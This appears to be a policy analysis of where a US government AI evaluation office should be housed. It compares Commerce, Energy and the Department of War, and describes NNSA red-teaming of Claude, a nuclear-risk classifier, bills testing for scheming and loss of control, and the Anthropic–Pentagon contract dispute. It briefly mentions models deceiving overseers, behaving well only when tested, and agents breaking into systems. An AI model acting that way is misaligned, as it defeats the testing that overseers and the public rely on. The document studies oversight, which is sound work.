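The combined agencies did worst. After Carrigan adjusted for agencies' funding and political leanings, the gap was about 9.5 points, roughly a fifth of the typical combined agency's score. A Cato Institute review of his 2017 book of the same name puts the combined agencies 32% below other regulators and 17% below agencies that don't regulate. The dissertation's figures put them 24% and 15% lower, because the review's percentages are actually how much higher the other two groups scored.

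These results support the general suspicion of dual mandates, but one detail counts against the usual explanation that promotion crowds out safety. If it did, the regulatory programmes in combined agencies should have scored lower than those agencies' other programmes, but they averaged 49.0 and the others 48.2. Both kinds of work suffered about equally, which looks more like the result of bad organisation than of sacrificing regulation to please an industry.

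Carrigan used surveys of federal employees from 2006 and 2008 to examine whether staff were confused about their goals. In combined agencies, 29% strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to their agency's priorities, compared with about 32% elsewhere. But accounting for this difference reduced the estimated penalty for combining functions by only 14%.

His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), offers a better explanation. Agencies with more programmes perform worse largely because they have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies. The Center already has such conflicting duties and would keep them if it moved to another department. Commerce could reduce the conflict by giving the Center's promotional duties to another office, without moving the testers.

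#### Limits of the data

The scores have several weaknesses. The budget office was part of the administration whose programmes it rated, and politically conservative agencies scored higher. An ideological difference about as large as that between the Labor and Interior departments went with a difference of 11 points, more than the effect of combining functions, although Carrigan's main estimate accounts for ideology. An agency could score well by meeting modest goals without making anyone much safer. The data also included only 11 agencies that did nothing but regulate.

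The more important limit for choosing a host is that Carrigan compared agencies rather than whole departments. One of his calculations uses only differences between agencies within the same department. It can suggest that an agency in Commerce would do better with one kind of job than two, but it can't show that an evaluator with a single job would do worse in Commerce than in Energy.

#### His doubts about splitting agencies

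Carrigan also used a mathematical model to ask when politicians should combine two functions. In the model, a combined agency doesn't know exactly how much its political superiors value each goal, so it hedges by dividing its effort more evenly than it otherwise would. This wastes some effort, but the agency can move staff and money between the functions when circumstances change, which two separate agencies cannot easily do.

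The hedging does little harm, and the flexibility is worth little, when the same outside events help or hinder both growth and safety. Both the harm and the benefit grow when events affect the two goals in unrelated ways. The agencies with the most visible conflicts may therefore lose the most from splitting the two missions.

The same reasoning applies to testing and standards at the Center. If a developer suddenly released a much more capable model, a combined office could move its standards staff to testing the next day. If the work were split between two departments, they would first have to agree on who would lend the staff and who would pay them. The benefit of adding promotion is harder to see, because the people who lobby foreign governments for American companies probably wouldn't be much help in testing a model for biological weapons risks.

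In the 2017 book, Carrigan still concludes that combining functions is sometimes better than separating them. The MMS's revenue office shows that an agency can keep its functions well separated without splitting up. Commerce could protect the Center in the same way, by giving it its own budget line and setting rules on who may edit a report, but a later secretary could undo those rules.

### The British counterexample

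Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence against the strong version of the argument. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also carrying out the government's plan to expand the use of AI, according to the department's annual report for 2025–26. The department has designated the first AI Growth Zones, where the government helps companies build data centres, and set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British AI.

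The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a department with a growth mission can host a strong evaluator. The institute says it tests leading models before release and has more than £15 million in research grants. Those grants are worth about twice the Center's annual appropriation, though they may be spread over more than one year. The institute has several times the Center's total money and staff. Transformer reports that Anthropic's safety document for Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 each list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none from the Center.

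One reason for the difference is political support. The British institute began as a £100 million task force that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023, before it had a settled place among the departments, and later ministers kept funding it. It also has allies in the security services. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as interim director. A minister who wanted to weaken the institute would probably have to overcome objections from outside DSIT.

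Britain also has less to lose from a bad result. Its institute mostly tests models from American companies, so a delay would hurt Britain much less than the United States. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. The British institute has therefore rarely had to report on a national champion, which weakens the comparison considerably.

But DSIT has reason to please American developers, because it wants them to invest in Britain. In February 2025 it changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name, four months before Lutnick made a similar change in the United States. At the same time, it announced that it would work with Anthropic on using AI to support growth. That did not stop the institute from continuing to test Anthropic's models and report faults in them.

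The Center's history supports the same conclusion. In late 2024, when it was already part of Commerce, the Center and the British institute published joint evaluations of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. In 2026 the administration stopped the Center's publications. Commerce had a growth mission both times, so the mission alone cannot explain the change. The change in political leaders is the more likely cause, and the same leaders would also appoint the secretary of energy, war or state.

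The weaker version of the argument still holds. A growth mission gives a secretary a reason to avoid bad news, and the Center has little legal protection against a secretary who acts on it. The British institute has relied more on political goodwill than on law, and the Sovereign AI Unit could soon test that goodwill more severely. If DSIT backed a British developer and the institute then found the company's model dangerous, the department would have public money at stake in the company and would also control the report.

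## The Department of Energy as host

Energy could give the Center much of what NIST lacks, including secure laboratories, supercomputers and thousands of scientists with security clearances. Its nuclear weapons experts have tested a commercial AI model since 2024, and a Senate bill would put the department in charge of mandatory tests for many other dangers. But Energy also promotes AI, and its laboratories use some of the models it would have to evaluate. Its staff also know far more about nuclear weapons than about most of the Center's other subjects.

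### Laboratories, computers and money

The department has 17 national laboratories. They employed more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to a 2024 Senate bill on AI in the department. Contractors run all but one of the laboratories and can pay their employees more than the federal pay scale allows. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design nuclear weapons, Sandia engineers most of the non-nuclear parts, and all three work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

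The NNSA spends about $25 billion a year, so it spends the equivalent of the Center's $10 million appropriation in less than four hours. The department's Office of Science, which oversees ten other laboratories, has a budget of roughly $8 billion. But neither has much money to spare. The NNSA is replacing ageing warheads and rebuilding the plants that make their parts, and an AI office would compete with that work for funds.

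Energy's laboratories held the top three places in the November 2025 Top500 ranking of the world's supercomputers.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main use | Speed in exaflops | Graphics or similar processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | Classified weapons simulations | 1.8 | About 44,000 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | Open science | 1.4 | About 38,000 |
| Aurora | Argonne | Open science | 1.0 | About 64,000 |

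At that speed El Capitan would take about 21 months to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Training an AI model requires less precise arithmetic, which the machine does many times faster. Testers only run a finished model, which takes far less computing than training, so a small share of any of these machines would be enough.

The three machines use AMD or Intel processors, while leading developers have mostly built their software for chips from Nvidia, Google or Amazon, so some models would need adapting. Scientists already compete for time on Frontier and Aurora, and El Capitan is mainly for simulating warheads. Getting a new machine can take years. Livermore announced the contract for El Capitan in 2019, and the machine first topped the ranking in November 2024.

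The department has since tried to buy computers faster by sharing the work with industry. In October 2025 it announced a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle for a machine at Argonne with 100,000 Nvidia processors, and another with AMD for two machines at Oak Ridge. Transformer was probably referring to deals like these when it listed a supercomputing agreement with AI companies among Energy's advantages.

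### Why some nuclear tests need secret data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category of secret called Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the information. Other government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it. How that rule applies to a sentence written by an AI model is unsettled. A government laboratory would probably have to treat a model's correct answer about weapon design as secret.

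Plenty of information about nuclear weapons is public, though some of it is outdated and some is deliberately vague. A useful test of whether a model could help a hostile state build a bomb would cover the few details that still hold a weapons programme back, and only people who know how the weapons work can identify those. Their list of questions would interest a spy even without the answers, because it would show which details matter.

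Grading the answers is even harder. A physicist without access to the classified data could mistake several pages of confident but unworkable physics for a danger, and overlook a short remark that would save a weapons designer years. A laboratory also couldn't simply tell the developer which answers were right, because that would confirm which of the model's statements about weapons are true.

Radiological tests need this knowledge less often. A "dirty bomb" spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives and requires no nuclear weapon design, so radiation specialists could write many of the questions from public sources. They would need secret information for some subjects, such as how to get material past border detectors. Some information in biology and chemistry is also secret, but no law makes a whole area of knowledge in either field secret from the moment it is created. Energy's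 legal position is therefore unique only for nuclear weapons.

### The NNSA's work with Anthropic

The NNSA and Anthropic began working together in April 2024, before Biden's memorandum of October 2024 told Energy to run classified tests. By November they were testing whether Anthropic's model Claude would reveal sensitive nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

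NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, Anthropic said in August 2025. They then gave the company a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically.

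Checking the classifier was awkward because the NNSA had to keep its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Instead of using real conversations, Anthropic generated more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. Anthropic made changes and the two repeated the process.

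The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that flags none of 80 harmless prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Even at a rate of 1%, if one nuclear conversation in a thousand were dangerous, the classifier would flag about ten harmless conversations for each dangerous one it caught.

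The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic used it on real conversations, flagging people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A further step that summarised flagged conversations together then identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. These are the company's own results, and it called the deployment experimental.

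Anthropic and the NNSA published how well the classifier recognises a dangerous question, but not how well Claude answers one. An official deciding whether to release a model would care more about the answers. The partnership also took 16 months to produce an announced safeguard, and Anthropic released several new models in that time. Still, the work shows that a company will let weapons scientists attack its model without a law forcing it to, and that those scientists can turn secret knowledge into a tool that people without clearances can use.

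### OpenAI and the Genesis Mission

OpenAI has worked with the laboratories both to study its models' risks and to put the models to use. In July 2024 it announced a study with Los Alamos of how its models could help people with laboratory tasks in biology, such as growing cells. The study was to include novices as well as experts, because a model that guides a beginner through such work could also help a beginner misuse it. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for scientists at all three weapons laboratories. That agreement was mainly about research, but it also provided for OpenAI staff with clearances to advise on safety.

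On 24 November 2025, President Trump greatly expanded the department's role in AI with the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The Genesis Mission is a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. It connects the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one secure platform, where researchers are to train models and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments.

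The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The secretary then had to identify the available computers within 90 days and try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge within 270 days, by 21 August 2026. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic described its agreement as the next stage of a relationship that already included the nuclear classifier and the use of Claude at Lawrence Livermore.

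The order requires security checks on users, protection of classified data and compliance with export controls, but it does not require anyone to test the models for dangerous capabilities. The secretary's annual report must cover the platform's progress, scientific advances, partnerships and commercialisation, but not accidents or misuse. So although Genesis gives Energy better computers and closer contact with developers, both of which would help an evaluator, it does not make the department responsible for evaluation.

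### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed giving the Department of Energy responsibility for AI safety evaluation in September 2025. Their press release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025), presented the evaluation programme as a way to track risks to national security, civil liberties and workers. The bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), gives no reason for choosing Energy and never mentions nuclear weapons, NIST or the Center.

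#### Who would have to take part

The bill covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a model for commercial use, if the model's training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. That protects companies from sudden changes, but it would also delay coverage of dangerous models trained with less computing.

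Developers would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over their code, training data, model weights and details of how they trained the model. Nobody could release a covered model, even as open source, without complying. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. At the minimum rate, a full year of refusal would cost $365 million, less than 2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

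The bill requires participation but sets no pass mark, so a developer that handed over everything and took the tests could apparently release a model that did very badly on them. But the bill also sets no deadline for Energy to finish a test and provides no appeal, so a secretary who wanted to delay a release could perhaps argue that the developer had not finished taking part.

#### What Energy would test

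Energy would have 90 days to set up the programme, which would run classified tests to estimate how likely a model was to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term covers use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control, and scheming, in which a model deceives the people in charge of it. It also covers serious erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets.

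Testers would try to break a model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those they expect real attackers to use. The programme would also arrange independent assessments where it could, give each developer a formal report, and recommend ways to contain the risks it found.

The list fits Energy poorly. The department has no special knowledge of civil liberties or of competition between companies, and the definition of loss of control is too broad to give testers much guidance. It includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, even writing 200 words when asked for 100. Energy would have to decide which failures were serious enough to count.

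The demand for model weights suits Energy better. Any department that collected the weights of every leading American model would become one of the most attractive targets for foreign spies. Energy has guarded nuclear weapon designs for decades, though not always successfully, and NIST has no comparable experience.

#### What would go to Congress

Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight and update it at least once a year. In the plan, the secretary would summarise the test results, recommend standards, certification and licensing, and propose ways to monitor AI chips and cloud computing automatically. The secretary would also say whether the work needed a new office, a new agency or more money.

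Energy would also tell Congress whether it thought AI could become superintelligent, which roughly means able to match or exceed people at most tasks, act on its own for long periods and potentially change itself to escape control. If that seemed likely, the programme would have to propose options for managing it, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

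These reports might be the bill's most valuable product, because Congress depends heavily on developers for evidence about their own models. But the bill does not require Energy to publish them, and it classifies the tests even when their subject does not involve nuclear secrets.

#### Gaps in the bill

The bill provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted, so Energy would have to start testing every major model within three months using money Congress had given it for something else. Chemical Facility Security News also called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme because of the fines, and expected it to turn into active regulation. That description seems fair for the duty to hand over information, although Energy would get no explicit power to reject a model.

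The text also has no clause on trade secrets, although it lets Energy demand a company's most valuable property. Other laws restrict what officials may disclose, but developers would probably want more specific protection before handing over their weights.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published a favourable analysis of the bill, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). It argues that developers should disclose information before they begin training a model or use it internally, because a sufficiently capable model could do harm before its release. The bill goes a little further towards this than the analysis suggests. Its definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to start a training run, and the secretary could request information even if no release was planned. But nobody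 would have to tell Energy that a training run had begun, so the secretary might not know to ask.

#### Its prospects

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. In June 2026, the bill-tracking website Legisletter's page *S. 2938* still listed that as the latest action. In September the sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing AI agents that had broken into public websites and systems. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election.

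The choice of committee is a further obstacle, because Hawley and Blumenthal needed the Senate Commerce Committee to give up a role for the department it oversees. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, was then discussing a rival measure with Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the measure would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products.

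The committee does not appear to have acted on their bill by the start of December 2026, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless passed before then. Other lawmakers show little interest in making Energy the main regulator. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes frontier-safety proposals that would rely on Commerce, NIST, Homeland Security or a new agency, but none that would rely on Energy.

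### A narrower bill on nuclear risks

In July 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, introduced a bill for a compulsory programme much closer to Energy's expertise. The AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act would direct the NNSA, through the energy secretary, to establish a programme for evaluating nuclear-related risks, according to AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026*.

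The national laboratories would test whether a model could produce sensitive nuclear information or get around its safeguards. They would also look for deception and unpredictable behaviour in high-stakes settings. Only companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years would have to provide secure access and technical information, as 890 KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* reported. Deseret News (2026) gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as examples of such companies.

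An investment threshold is easier to check than a computing threshold, but it could miss a small company that cheaply adapted a powerful open-weight model for nuclear physics. In other respects the bill improves on Hawley and Blumenthal's. It protects trade secrets and gives the laboratories a subject they understand better than anyone else. Congress would get a first report within a year and annual updates for the rest of the seven-year programme.

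Jacobs and Maloy have not publicly committed to Energy for anything broader. In November 2026, they and the Democrat Don Beyer outlined a bill that would require safety plans, incident reports and outside checks from frontier developers, and would create emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), did not name a department to administer the bill.

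### Energy's own stake in AI

The conflict between safety and promotion would remain if the Center moved to Energy. In the Energy Department's announcement of Genesis, Secretary Chris Wright wanted "to ensure that America is the global leader in artificial intelligence". The programme's goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. A secretary committed to these goals would not welcome a report that one of the programme's main models was unsafe.

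Energy also has closer business ties with AI developers than Commerce does. Its laboratories use the developers' models and build computers with the developers' suppliers. In July 2025 the department chose four of its sites, Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River, for AI data centres and power plants. If developers leased that land, the department might be testing its own tenants' models.

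Even the nuclear work had a second purpose, which was to find ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments. By August 2025 the NNSA had been working on this with Anthropic for more than a year, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). A team that wants a model for its own work may be quicker to look for a fix than to advise against using it.

A reasonable reply is that a laboratory using a model with weapons data has a strong reason to find out whether the model leaks secrets or ignores instructions, because the laboratory would suffer the damage. Energy also works with so many developers that a bad finding about one of them need not stop Genesis. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is one of the NNSA's main duties, so a secretary who suppressed a nuclear warning would be failing at the department's own job.

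The reply is much weaker for other dangers. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would still be useful to physicists at Livermore, so Energy would have to weigh public safety against its own programmes.

The department's record of checking itself is also poor. By the late 1980s, safety problems and contamination at the weapons plants it inherited from the Atomic Energy Commission had become a national scandal. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, independent of the department, to review the plants' safety and advise the secretary. Although that failure concerned factories rather than software and Energy has changed a great deal since, an AI evaluator there might work under similar conditions to the plants, where secrecy kept outsiders away and managers had production targets to meet.

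### Cyberattacks and model behaviour

Energy has cyber expertise, particularly at the Idaho, Sandia and Pacific Northwest national laboratories, which study how to protect power grids and industrial equipment. That expertise would apply if an AI model attacked a power station. But most of the incidents that alarmed Congress in 2026 involved agents breaking into ordinary websites and company systems, where the NSA and private security firms have more experience. Trump also passed over Energy in June when he chose departments to set up the classified cyber tests.

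Tests for deception are a newer field. AI developers, the British institute and a few small research groups have done much of the work, and their methods change from month to month. Nuclear expertise is little help in determining whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. Energy's laboratories employ many capable statisticians and computer scientists who could learn this work, but they would start behind the Center.

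If Congress moved the whole Center, its staff could bring that knowledge with them. They might not have to relocate, since some already work in San Francisco, about an hour's drive from Lawrence Livermore. But people who joined a small civilian office might not want to work at a weapons laboratory or go through a long security investigation. For an office this small, losing even five of its best researchers would outweigh the benefit of a faster computer.

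### Contractors and secrecy

A contractor running a laboratory can hire quickly, but the laboratory's agreements with companies usually need the department's approval, and the parties have to settle who owns any discoveries. Scientists who work with Restricted Data also need clearances, which can take many months. A developer planning to release a model in three weeks could not wait for the agreement or the clearances.

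Much of this delay comes from starting from scratch each time. The Genesis order required the secretary to write standard agreements for sharing models and data, and clear policies on intellectual property. Energy could sign an agreement with each developer in advance, keep a group of cleared testers ready, and begin work as soon as a new model arrived. Anthropic's 16 months included time spent working out how to collaborate, so later projects should be faster.

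Secrecy is harder to overcome. Releasing Restricted Data without first declassifying it is illegal, so even a secretary who favored openness could not simply publish a test of an AI model's nuclear knowledge. The habit of secrecy could spread to other subjects if the same people handled them on the same secure computers. Independent researchers could not then check the methods, and a secretary could use secrecy as an excuse to withhold an embarrassing result.

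The department can avoid some of this by choosing where to run each test. The Office of Science's laboratories mostly do open research and publish their results, so they could host the tests that need no secret data. For nuclear tests, Energy could still publish which model it tested, when, and whether it found a serious problem, as long as those facts revealed nothing about weapons.

### A separate office inside Energy

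Congress could reduce the conflict with Genesis by giving the evaluator its own office, possibly in the NNSA, whose staff by law take orders only from their own superiors and the secretary. So the under secretary for science, Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, could not tell them to soften a finding. But the NNSA exists for nuclear work, and its managers would probably give biology and deception less attention and classify more than they needed to.

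An office reporting directly to the secretary would suit the Center's range of subjects better. Energy already has one with a similar purpose, the Office of Enterprise Assessments, which inspects the safety and security of the department's sites but runs none of them. An AI office on that model would need its own budget line and a director with no role in Genesis, the data-centre sites or contracts with developers. It could hire a laboratory to run a particular test but write the conclusions itself, so that a contractor hoping for more work from a developer would not decide them.

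Either office would still report to a secretary responsible for Genesis. Congress could require the secretary to respond publicly to the office's warnings, as the secretary already must with the nuclear safety board's recommendations. For an AI model, the secretary might have to respond within days, before the developer released the model, and put any nuclear details in a classified annex for Congress.

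## The Department of War as host

The Department of War has more money than any other candidate host, and its staff know how attackers break into computer networks because they do it themselves. But the department also buys AI models, and in 2026 it tried to cut off one of the leading developers after a disagreement over how it could use that company's models. An evaluator in the department would have been testing those models while its own managers were fighting the company in court.

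### Money, secure networks and expertise

The department asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in fiscal year 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. The sum covered drones, ground vehicles, ships and supporting software, with only $200 million specifically for AI and automation. Congress doesn't have to grant the request, but even $200 million is 20 times the Center's annual appropriation.

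The Department of War also has experience running advanced models on secure computers. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. An evaluator in the department could use the same networks. New developers might still have a long wait, because the department took 18 months to vet Anthropic for a top secret clearance.

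The department's expertise matches the Center's main subjects better than Energy's does. The NSA and Cyber Command know how to attack foreign networks. Army scientists at Fort Detrick in Maryland study dangerous pathogens, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency works on countering chemical and biological weapons. War would have to turn to Energy's laboratories only for the design of nuclear weapons.

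### What the department has tested

DARPA, the department's research agency, has produced some of the most informative public results. Its AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year competition to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help, and many entries used commercial language models. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

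The competition was meant to help defenders, but attackers also need to find flaws, so the results are evidence about both uses. They are weaker evidence about any particular model, since DARPA compared whole systems that combined models with other software. DARPA has also funded research on fooling AI systems and, in a newer programme called SABER, on building a team to attack the military's AI in realistic conditions. Its programmes usually end after a few years. DARPA could develop tests for the Center, but it isn't set up to run them on every new model.

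The NSA opened its AI Security Center in September 2023 to protect AI systems important to national security from theft and tampering. In April 2024 the center published advice on deploying AI securely, written with other American agencies and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Biden's memorandum that October gave the center 120 days to develop fast, classified tests of how much a model could help with cyberattacks. Trump's June 2026 order again relies on the NSA for classified cyber tests. The NSA appears to have published no scores for named models, so outsiders can't judge how good its tests are.

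The department's AI office has tested models for more ordinary failures. In a trial it reported in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three language models on military medical tasks, such as summarising a doctor's notes. They recorded more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases. The trial was useful, but a count of findings doesn't show how often a model fails or how much harm a failure would do.

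War also tests each new Claude model before using it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department and the companies that run its cloud computers give the model prompts resembling real tasks, then compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. They are the closest thing War has to the Center's pre-deployment evaluations, but they are designed to decide whether the department should use a model, so a model could pass and still help a terrorist make a pathogen.

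### The AI office and its mission

The obvious place for the Center in War would be the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which combined several earlier data and AI teams. In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering. He wanted to carry out the White House's instruction to "drive AI adoption", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). A defence official told MeriTalk that the change would not add "review layers". By then the office had lost many of its senior leaders and technical staff.

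In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the office 30 days to define measures of how quickly its main projects deployed AI, and told it to report on them at least monthly after that. In a speech reported in the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he listed testing and evaluation among the areas where barriers to progress now counted as "operational risks". A special team under the same under secretary could waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth may have meant slow paperwork rather than the tests themselves, but an evaluator who needed another month would still have had to ask for it in an office that reported its deployment speed to the secretary.

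The department renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, following Trump's September order on terminology. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reported that the office's programmes did not change. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the office's head, Cameron Stanley, described its mission as using the technology to "ensure decisive military superiority across every domain", and the department wants the office to create an "SI-First" military.

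The office already supplies many of the products that an evaluator would have to judge. It launched GenAI.mil, which offers generative AI tools to all the department's military, civilian and contract employees. It also supports the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders analyse intelligence and choose targets. If the Center found a serious fault in a model on GenAI.mil, its colleagues might have to withdraw a tool that people across the department relied on.

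Soldiers' strong interest in reliable equipment, the usual defense of the Department of War as host, covers faults that would hurt the user, such as a misread satellite image, but not dangers to everyone else. The same limit applies to Energy's laboratories. Even for military uses, the officials who must meet deployment targets are rarely the people a bad model would hurt.

### The dispute with Anthropic

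In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, officials asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal weapons that operated without human control. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for surveillance.

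Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the department. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, according to the court's order. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

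Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as War up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said he thought they were "very close".

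#### Two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The two courts also reached opposite final decisions.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
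|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether motive matters | Yes, the law concerns sabotage and similar hostile acts | No, restrictions trained into Claude can count as manipulation |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it publicly | Because Anthropic refused its contract terms |
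| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The department won, by two votes to one |

The different laws explain much of this, and the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the Californian decision, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But they disagreed with Lin about why the department had acted. As a result, War can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in the department's work, but other departments may still use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

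#### How it could have drawn in an evaluator

The department's regulations assign the risk assessment for a designation to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating the contract. His four-page memorandum is dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael later said that his office had taken over AI risk assessments after a reorganisation because it had the expertise. The AI office also reports to Michael, so if the Center had been part of that office, he would have been the obvious person to ask it for evidence.

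The memorandum needed better evidence. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the court found no evidence that the company could access a model after the department installed it. The department then shifted to arguing that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but the official record contained no explanation of why the department's own tests of each new version would miss such tampering. The department also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models whose workings people can't inspect.

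A competent evaluator could have told Michael most of this in an afternoon, but he might not have wanted to hear it, since the secretary had already publicly called the decision final. An evaluator under Michael could have given him an honest answer that he then left out, or produced something that supported the decision. Either would have damaged its reputation with developers.

Under the appeals court's ruling, a developer that trains its model to refuse can be a supply-chain risk whatever its motives. When the Center tests a model's safeguards, it normally treats a refusal to help with something dangerous as a good result, but a military buyer may see the same refusal as a defect. If the evaluator sat in War, its report praising a model's safeguards could become evidence against the company, unless a later court agrees with the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who thought the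 law should cover only deceptive or subversive manipulation.

The department did have a reasonable concern, because an army can't plan an operation around software that might reject a request. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials would have to call the company to ask for an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for a buyer to choose another supplier, which Lin said the department was free to do, but it has little to do with whether a model endangers the public.

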